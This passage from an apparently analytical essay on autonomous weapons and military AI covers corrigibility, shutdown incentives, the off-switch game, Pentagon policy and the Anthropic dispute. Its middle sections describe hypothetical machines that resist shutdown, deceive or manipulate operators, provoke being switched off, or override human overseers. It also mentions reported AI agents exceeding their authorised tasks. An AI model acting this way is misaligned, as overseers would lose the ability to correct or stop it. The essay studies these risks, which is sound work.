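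His second thesis, "instrumental convergence", holds that some means are useful for almost any end. Suppose a robot boat has the goal of keeping a harbour free of mines. If someone switches the boat off, it can't clear any more mines, so staying switched on serves the goal. Keeping the goal also serves it, because a boat reassigned to fishing won't clear mines. More fuel, better sensors and extra boats would help too. The boat has a reason to avoid shutdown only in the sense that plans in which it keeps running score higher, so nobody has to give it a survival instinct or a love of power.

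A modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that it has succeeded by checking them again, and if it has no other goal, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks. A machine told to destroy 32 tanks could similarly keep attacking the wrecks.

The thesis matters most to an army when it needs to stop fighting. Suppose a system has the goal of destroying the enemy's missile launchers, and the two governments agree to a ceasefire after the system has destroyed 60% of them. Its owners now want peace, but attacking the other 40% would still serve its goal, and an order to stand down would be an obstacle. Its earlier good behaviour would offer little reassurance. Bostrom warns that a machine may cooperate as long as cooperation serves its goal, then change abruptly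 when its situation changes.

But the thesis is about what would be useful to a machine, and a useful step may not be worth the effort. A boat on a one-hour mission gains almost nothing from acquiring more boats. Bostrom is mainly concerned with hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, and he expects machines to recognise more often that such steps are useful as they become more intelligent. He also describes exceptions, such as a machine that changes its own goals so that others will trust it. The argument gives designers good reason to expect a pressure against shutdown, but they can't use it to work out how strong the pressure will be in a particular weapon.

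### What a corrigible machine would have to do

The obvious remedy is to make machines corrigible. Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, require at least that a corrigible machine:

- tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
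- preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

It is hard to write a goal that produces this behaviour. Designers could penalise deception, but a machine with a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do it that their definition didn't cover. A planning system that lost points for withholding information from its commander might bury the crucial fact on page 90 of a report. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would prefer a machine that had no incentive to mislead anyone.

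Designers could also reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose a planning system expects 10 points from finishing an operation. If it gets 2 points for shutting down on request, it loses 8 points with each shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent the request, perhaps by making the operation look better than it is. If it gets 20 points, it has a reason to provoke the request, and alarming its operators would be an effective way to do so. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the system still expects 10 points from finishing. If it finds an undefended enemy base and now expects 15, it would lose 5 points by shutting down and again has a reason to prevent the request.

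The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had suggested adjusting the reward continually so that the machine is always indifferent to the button. If nobody presses it, the machine receives *N*, its score on the normal goal. If somebody does, the machine receives *S* + *f*, where *S* is its score for shutting down properly and

*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses).

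The machine's expected total is then the same in both cases, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. After a press, it can no longer affect *f*, so it does best by shutting down properly.

Soares and colleagues found two problems with this ingenious solution. One is that an indifferent machine won't accept even the smallest loss to make sure that the systems it builds can be switched off. Suppose the planner writes the software for fifty drones, and including a stop command would delay the operation by one second. The planner expects the same total whether or not anyone presses stop, so it gains nothing from drones that can stop, and it leaves the command out to save the second.

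The other problem is that the machine can raise its expected score by arranging to be switched off when it has bad luck. Suppose a mission is worth 10 if the weather clears and 0 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. A machine that simply waits expects 5. But its compensation for being switched off equals what it expects in the cases where nobody presses the button. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the weather stays bad, the remaining cases all have clear skies and are worth 10. The compensation is then also 10, so the machine's expected score doubles although the weather is just as likely to be bad. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever a mission went wrong, so that people would switch it off.

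Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the second problem, but that the first would be harder. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. They also pointed out that shutting down is hard to define. A machine in charge of a building site could endanger people by stopping all the cranes at once, and a bomber can't safely switch itself off in mid-air.

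The results show that the instruction "obey the stop order and otherwise pursue the mission" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how much of the mission the machine should give up to remain stoppable. They don't show that real machines will resist shutdown. The researchers studied simplified models and did not expect anyone to install this particular button in a real machine.

### The off-switch game

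Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot should treat the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that the action was bad, which an accidental power cut would not be.

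Suppose a drone is considering an attack on a vehicle. There is a 90% chance that the vehicle is a rocket launcher, in which case the attack is worth +10 to the drone's owners. There is a 10% chance that it is an ambulance, in which case the attack is worth −30. Switching off is worth 0. If the drone attacks at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6.

If it defers to an overseer who always recognises an ambulance, the attack goes ahead only against launchers, and the expected value is

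0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The drone gains 3 by asking, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working. Its uncertainty creates this incentive, so no penalty or special reward for shutdown is necessary.

Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the vehicle is a launcher or an ambulance. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × (−30) × *e* = 9 − 12*e*.

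This is less than 6 when *e* is above 0.25. Beyond that point, a machine that maximises expected value does better by overruling people than by asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Their game leaves out the harm from waiting, which can be great in war because the launcher may fire or drive away. If waiting lowers the payoff by *d* whatever the overseer decides, deferring is worth 9 − 12*e* − *d*. The drone then defers only if *e* is below (3 − *d*)/12.

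| Cost of waiting | The drone defers only if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 or more | It never gains by deferring |

In the last row, the drone has no reason to wait even for an overseer who never makes a mistake.

The kind of mistake the overseer makes also matters. An overseer who approves everything never blocks a good attack, but he also lets through every attack on an ambulance. Deferring to him is worth 9 − 3 = 6, the same as acting alone, and less if there is any delay. If operators mostly accept what the machine recommends, as some evidence suggests, the machine gains little by consulting them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to robots with any beliefs and people with any pattern of errors, and found that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

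### A machine that thinks soldiers judge badly

Suppose the drone's designers agree with Arkin that soldiers under stress judge badly, or the drone learns this from combat records. It estimates that an overseer under fire is wrong 30% of the time. Deferring is then worth 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 and acting alone is worth 6, so the drone ignores the overseer even though nothing has malfunctioned. The belief that machines judge better than soldiers was supposed to make the drone trustworthy, but here it causes the drone to override human control.

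The problem with letting the drone overrule the soldier is that it uses its own estimates to decide whether anyone may correct those estimates. Someone who accepts Arkin's case might see nothing wrong with overruling the soldier, because it does produce better results on average if all the drone's estimates are right.

Suppose the true chance of an ambulance is still 10%, but the drone wrongly estimates it at 1%. It therefore calculates that attacking at once is worth 9.9 − 0.3 = 9.6, and that deferring to someone with error rate *e* is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e*. It will defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 3% of the time, so it overrules a soldier who is wrong 10% of the time. At the true 10% chance, deferring to him would have been worth 9 − 1.2 = 7.8, compared with 6 for attacking at once. The drone's overconfidence makes it more likely to attack an ambulance and also leads it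 to overrule the person who could have stopped the attack.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. A drone that was uncertain about every target would send its operators more questions than they could answer. The researchers also found that adding artificial uncertainty reduces a machine's usefulness more sharply when it has more actions to choose from, as a military planning system usually would.

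In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about what is best. The authors note that if there were other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. A military machine usually has many other sources, including radar, maps and reports from other units.

Soares and colleagues had a more basic worry about relying on uncertainty. A machine may be uncertain about some things and fixed on others. They imagine a machine that is built to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is uncertain only about what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Similarly, a weapon might ask its commander which targets he values most, yet not allow for the possibility that its designers chose the wrong method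 for turning his answers into a goal.

An army could make the weapon unable to fire without an electrical signal from the operator. This works well if the machine cannot bypass the circuit, but less well if the machine also selects what the operator sees. A machine with a reason to get approval could show the operator the pictures in which an ambulance looks most like a launcher.

### A stop signal that the enemy can use

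The off-switch game has only two players, a person and a robot, and both want what is best for the person. A weapon also has an enemy who wants to switch it off. The enemy may jam or seize any channel that lets the owner stop the weapon.

Jamming can defeat a whole fleet of drones that turn back when they lose contact. If the drones are designed to carry on instead, their owner can no longer stop them, even if the target turns out to be a refugee column. Designers have to choose between these failures in advance, because a drone that has lost contact cannot determine what its owner would have ordered. The Soviet Perimeter system was an extreme example of carrying on, since it treated losing contact with the leaders as a reason to pass on the authority to launch.

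Encryption helps against forged orders. The drones can require a secret code with each command, so an enemy with an ordinary transmitter can't impersonate headquarters. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming, though, and an enemy who captures a control station or bribes a clerk may obtain the codes.

Military use also complicates corrigibility. A household robot could perhaps accept a stop order from anybody, but a weapon must accept correction from its owner and refuse it from everyone else, so it has to judge which orders are genuine. If an air raid destroyed the headquarters and a surviving officer tried to call off an attack with yesterday's code on a borrowed radio, the order would look very much like a trick, and a weapon built to refuse false orders might refuse this real one.

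Suppose that obeying a forged stop order loses 10 units of value, because the weapon abandons a good attack, and that ignoring a genuine one loses 30. If a share *q* of the stop orders are genuine and the machine can't tell which, obeying them all loses an average of 10(1 − *q*) per order, and ignoring them all loses 30*q*. Ignoring them is better when *q* is below 25%. So if the owner sends ten genuine orders, 31 convincing forgeries are enough to make a machine that maximises expected value ignore its owner. Designers could prevent this by making the machine obey every order with a valid code, but then anyone who steals the codes can stop the whole force.

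Wiener considered "failsafe" devices, which steer a breakdown into a harmless form. A pump can be designed to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding. He thought these devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understand, but of very little value against dangers they haven't recognised. With weapons, it is also often unclear which failure would be harmless. A drone can ditch in an empty field, but a missile shield that shuts itself down leaves a city undefended.

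Some limits work without any message. A drone with half an hour of fuel will stop after half an hour whatever the enemy transmits, and a timer that nobody can reset by radio has the same effect. Such limits suit a single attack, but not a system that has to keep running for months to guard a country.

### Does a targeting system have goals?

The most common objection is that ordinary military software is nothing like the machines in these arguments. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, made an early version of it in a reply to Wiener four months after the article appeared. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's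 rules.

But Wiener's argument doesn't require the machine to have a will. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him about the danger of machines getting the upper hand, and he blamed "essentially intellectual laziness" in people. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are also close to what Bostrom later described. If a programmer intends the boat to clear mines, staying switched on may follow as a subsidiary aim, although the programmer never thought of it.

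Samuel's objection is much stronger for narrow systems. A drone's recognition software only labels pictures. It doesn't make plans or have information about its operator or off switch, so it cannot look for ways to prevent a shutdown. Soares and colleagues agree that simple machines are easy to switch off. In their view, the problem arises only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. A ship's gun or a tank classifier can still have a badly chosen goal, but engineers can withdraw and correct the system without resistance.

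A general-purpose agent, by contrast, is usually a language model connected to other software. Given a task, it makes a plan, runs programs, checks the results and tries something else if the plan fails. It can find ways to complete the task that nobody foresaw, and it has learned a great deal from human writing about how people supervise machines and can be fooled. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their AI agents had done things they were not authorised to do.

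These disclosures concern systems exceeding a task's limits rather than resisting shutdown, so they support the worry about goals more directly than the worry about off switches. It is also uncertain how well the theory fits language models. Soares and Hadfield-Menell both assume a machine that maximises the expected value of a definite goal. A language model may have no single goal that explains everything it does, which could make it less determined to finish a task than the machines in the theory. The lack of a single goal would also make it harder to predict, so experiments are needed to find out how such models behave in simulated crises.

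For now, the control problem probably applies less to weapons than to general-purpose software that plans operations, but the two may not stay separate. An army could put a thousand simple drones under the command of one general-purpose agent. An inspector examining one of the drones would find a recogniser, a motor and a working stop command, but the agent would decide where to send the drones and perhaps whether to pass on an order to stop.

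## The case for trusting machines with some decisions and not others

Many people would decide task by task what a machine may do alone, and let it do more as evidence about its performance builds up, because a ship's gun with six written conditions has very little in common with a general-purpose agent commanding a thousand drones. People who disagree about particular weapons share this approach. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants degrees of autonomy that depend on the risk. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons by target, place and time. Dario Amodei refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, but his objection was to today's models. In a statement that the Congressional Research Service quotes, he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

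### What makes a task safer to hand over

The target matters because a missile, unlike a person, cannot surrender or turn out to be a civilian. The setting matters because there are far fewer bystanders on the open sea than in a city. A longer mission gives the machine more chances to be wrong and the situation more time to change. It also helps if a person can abort the attack, and if a mistake can be put right afterwards, which is possible when a jammer brings down the wrong drone but not when someone is killed.

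Four of these features fit into a rough formula:

expected wrong attacks = *n* × *t* × *m* × (1 − *a*)

Here *t* is the length of the mission in hours, *n* is the number of civilians or civilian vehicles the machine's sensors detect each hour, *m* is the chance that the software mistakes any one of them for a target, and *a* is the chance that a supervisor stops the attack in time.

If unsupervised software mistakes 1% of the civilians and civilian vehicles it encounters for targets, the number of wrong attacks depends on where it is used and for how long. Over a country road where one civilian vehicle passes every two hours, a half-hour mission would produce an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 wrong attacks, or one in every 400 missions. Over a street where 200 civilians pass each hour, a six-hour mission would produce an average of 200 × 6 × 0.01 = 12. A supervisor who caught half of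 those mistakes would still leave six. These figures assume the software is equally accurate in both places, but it would probably do worse in the street. An army therefore can't judge whether a machine is reliable enough until it has specified the machine's mission.

### Four cases

| | Ship's gun against missiles | Drone hunting tanks under jamming | Drone hunting people in a town | Nuclear launch |
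|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Missiles | Tanks and their crews | Fighters among civilians | Cities or military forces |
| Setting | Open sea | Front line with few civilians | Streets and homes | Whole countries |
| Duration | Seconds for each attack | Perhaps half an hour | Hours | A single decision |
| Can a person abort? | Yes, though not always in time | Not while the radio is jammed | Only with a working link and close attention | Not after launch |
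| Result of a mistake | Usually wasted ammunition | Several deaths | Many deaths over time | Possibly a nuclear war |

The gun is the easiest case to accept, but the reasons for trusting it depend on the sea being empty. If the ship sails into a strait with airliners overhead, *n* rises sharply, and the captain should switch the gun back to requiring a person's approval for each shot.

Tanks are a harder case. A former official who worked on the Pentagon's policy argued in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, that the war in Ukraine has strengthened the case for drones that can cope with jamming. But jamming also prevents operators from aborting an attack, so the other conditions have to be more favourable. An army might use the drone only where scouts have just found no civilians, and only while that information is current.

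An army could also build up evidence in stages. Drones that home in on a tank an operator has marked will produce plenty of data about tracking, but none about choosing targets. To get that data, the army could have the software select a target on each mission while the operator still makes the decision, then compare their choices afterwards. It could then give the software more authority where its record was good.

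Every feature of the town drone's task counts against it, so someone who grades trust by task would not let it act without human control today. Unlike someone who objects on grounds of dignity, they would have to reconsider if the drone's record became good enough.

Nuclear launch is different because there is no track record to improve, so a rule of extending trust as evidence accumulates cannot justify automatic launch. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a complete ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee did not adopt a senator's separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

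### How the American directive grades weapons

The Pentagon directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) sorts weapons by how much scrutiny they need. It does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as a former official explained in War on the Rocks, though many people inside the Pentagon used to believe that American policy banned them.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a plan for testing. Before troops receive the weapon, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.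 By then, tests must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The US Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from these reviews:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against objects such as missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle;
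- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The ship's gun is therefore exempt. The tank drone is exempt if an operator picks a particular formation, but needs both reviews if it searches for any tank of a certain model. The drone in the town also needs both reviews because none of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people, but the officials could still approve it.

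Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The department wants to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not demand the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A weapon approved to hunt tanks in the desert would probably need a new review before an army could send it into farming villages.

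The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, a power Human Rights Watch called a significant loophole. The waiver does not cover testing or the requirement for human judgment, but three senior officials would no longer check either one. It is also unclear how much effect the reviews have had. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

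Classifying a weapon can be difficult too. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons meet several of the department's definitions, depending on their operating mode. A commander can therefore change a weapon's category by changing its mode.

### Did the Pentagon drop human judgment in 2026?

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch wrote that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

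If this means the memo cancelled the directive's requirement, it is probably wrong. The strategy and the directive are separate documents, and both the Congressional Research Service in April and the Arms Control Association in July described human judgment as a current requirement. The secretary must also notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

The memo may still have weakened the requirement in practice. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

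In June President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* states that the purpose is to keep up with AI's rapidly changing capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by the start of December, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text.

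The Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process and the human-judgment standard into law. Weapons would have to allow supervision and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, which would supply the kind of evidence needed to judge which decisions a weapon can be trusted to make. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office that would run the tests by two-thirds.

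### Michael's levels and Anthropic's exceptions

Michael said in March 2026 that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. His examples of low risk were the missile interceptor in space and the laser guarding sleeping soldiers. Hardly anyone objects to the laser, so these examples reveal little about where he would put the limit. He also raised with Anthropic the much harder case of a drone swarm.

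Michael said, according to SecurityWeek, that he put such scenarios to Anthropic during three months of talks and that it offered an exception for each one. He said he replied that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of this account. If it is roughly right, both sides were willing to allow AI more autonomy in some tasks than in others, but they disagreed about who should set the limits and whether a contract should fix them in advance.

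The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted on "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court filing, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Congressional Research Service gives another account of how the dispute started, citing reports that Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude and that officials then feared the company might try to limit its use. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

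The Pentagon argued that once it has acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating operations. The argument is partly democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the armed forces, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon also had a practical worry, as Michael wanted a supplier who would not "wig out in the middle".

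Anthropic replied that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This is a technical limit, like the maximum load a helicopter manufacturer specifies, and stating one is not an attempt to make military decisions. The comparison does not extend to the restriction on surveillance, which was mainly a judgment about how a government should treat its citizens.

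Even when a limit is technical, someone has to decide when the product no longer needs it. The company and the government could in principle have agreed on tests for lifting the restriction and on an independent body to run them. Without such an agreement, a company could keep the restriction longer than the evidence justifies, or a government could ignore it too soon.

Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. These descriptions come from a negotiator and a campaign group, and the contracts may contain further conditions. American policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so a company that accepts every lawful use lets the Pentagon decide whether to put its models in weapons, under rules the Pentagon can change.

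### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism protected by the First Amendment and had given it no chance to respond. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors, but called its broader measures "illegal and baseless". The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access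 to its models after delivery, but Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology, which would have treated it as essential rather than dangerous.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply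 Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

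Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely run a weapon. Amodei feared that a model would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse an order. A model that never refuses resolves only the Pentagon's concern.

The president has extended the Pentagon's approach to other suppliers. His June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

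### How the limits could drift

A critic can accept every verdict in the four cases and still expect armies to abandon them under pressure. An army that trusts a gun at sea may next want to use it near a port, and then over a city. Each step looks small, but ten changes that each make a weapon 10% more dangerous would leave it about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original (1.1^10). The American directive partly guards against this because the comparison is with the version officials last approved, not the most recent one, but this works only if someone keeps making the comparison.

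There are already signs of a drift away from human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. In the revised doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also allows that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true alongside the doctrine's expectations about future systems, since the official was describing the present.

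The armed forces are also creating an organisation with a strong interest in expanding autonomy. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). By early December project leaders had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command may gather better evidence about its machines than anyone has now, but it will probably also want to conclude that they can be trusted to act without human control.

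### What caution costs

The opposite objection is that careful grading leaves people unprotected while officials wait for evidence. The Pentagon made this point in October 2026 about defences against drones, though only some of these defences act alone. Its order, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires officials to treat delay itself as a risk and anyone who refuses a request to use such a defence to document the reason.

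A hypothetical laser would save three soldiers a year at a base under drone attack. Another six months of tests would reveal whether it has a fault that would otherwise cause it to shoot down a helicopter with ten people on board. On average, 1.5 more soldiers would die if the base waited for the tests. If the chance of the fault is 5%, the tests would save an average of 0.5 lives, so the base should use the laser now. If the chance is 20%, they would save two, so it should wait. At 15%, the expected number of deaths is the same either way.

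The argument from delay is strongest where people cannot do the job at all. The base may have no defence against fifty drones arriving at once except a machine that acts without human control. Delay can also cost lives in the case of the drone in the town, as Arkin would point out, but the army could send a remotely operated drone there instead.

The October order also lets officials grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. A time limit could reduce both dangers. The base would get its laser this month, and the approval would lapse after a year unless someone showed from the laser's record that it should be renewed. This would work less well if renewal became a formality, or if the laser had hardly fired that year, leaving almost no record to judge.

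## Do machines judge a crisis better than people?

On 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, a satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Tensions were high because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov judged the warning false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He could not be sure he was right until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and nothing had happened.

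Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected an American attack meant to cripple the Soviet Union to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. He was right to doubt the satellites, one of which had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch. The program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, which also reported the satellite's error.

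Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits Petrov's instinct and character for his conclusion that the alarm was false, and says it is unknown whether an AI system would have concluded the same. But the reasons he gave were logical, and probability theory supports them.

### Why the alarm was probably false

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded. It needs three numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Then the probability that an alarm means an attack is

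(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%.

In 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. The other 99,999,000 days would produce 99,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 100,989 alarms would be real, even though the system misses only 1% of attacks and gives a false alarm less than once every two years. A country that launched its missiles at every alarm would start about a hundred wars by mistake for each real attack it answered.

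The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If relations were so bad that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would raise it to about 50%. Petrov also had other evidence. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would start with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles is then 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack, and the probability of an attack falls from 50% to about 2%. If ground radar would by then have detected real missiles 95% of the time, the fact that it detected none lowers the probability to about 0.1%. But the radar could not have detected anything in the first few minutes, so at that stage the lack of a detection was very weak evidence against an attack.

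### What a machine would have to know

A computer can do this arithmetic faster than a frightened officer and without slips. It is much harder to give it the right numbers.

No country has ever launched a surprise attack with nuclear missiles, so nobody can calculate the daily chance of one from past cases. Someone has to estimate it and revise the estimate when relations get worse. The false alarm rate is also hard to estimate, because it changes with the conditions. If sunlight hits the clouds at an angle that causes a false alarm on 1 day in 10, an alarm on such a day has only about a 0.01% chance of being a real attack. A program that used the average false alarm rate would greatly overestimate that chance.

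The program would also have to treat five reports from one satellite as related evidence, because one patch of bright cloud could produce all five. If it treated them as independent, the first two would raise its estimate of the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 91%, and the third would raise it to near certainty.

Finally, the program would need to know what an American attack would be meant to achieve. Brookings points out that five missiles would have done little damage to the Soviet nuclear forces and would have provoked retaliation. The program could not learn this from satellite data. A modern language model could have learned it from books, but its training data probably also included accounts of Petrov, so asking it what to do about five missiles would be a poor test of its judgment.

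A machine with all this knowledge might judge as well as Petrov, and its judgment wouldn't depend on who was on duty. Another officer might have passed the warning on, though war might not have followed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack, according to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, a repost of a Wikipedia article. A system like Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, would have done nothing. Petrov's case shows that a person can judge well when a machine is wrong, but not how often people do.

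### Does emotion help or harm judgment?

Petrov also said he had a funny feeling in his gut and didn't want to make a mistake. Fear of a mistake could have pushed him either way, since an officer might be just as afraid of failing to report a real attack.

There is good evidence that some emotions do harm. Angry soldiers in Iraq were more likely to mistreat civilians, and stress may have led the crew of the Vincennes to mistake an airliner for an attacking aircraft. But those people were in or near combat. Fear may make a leader more careful when he has hours or days to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

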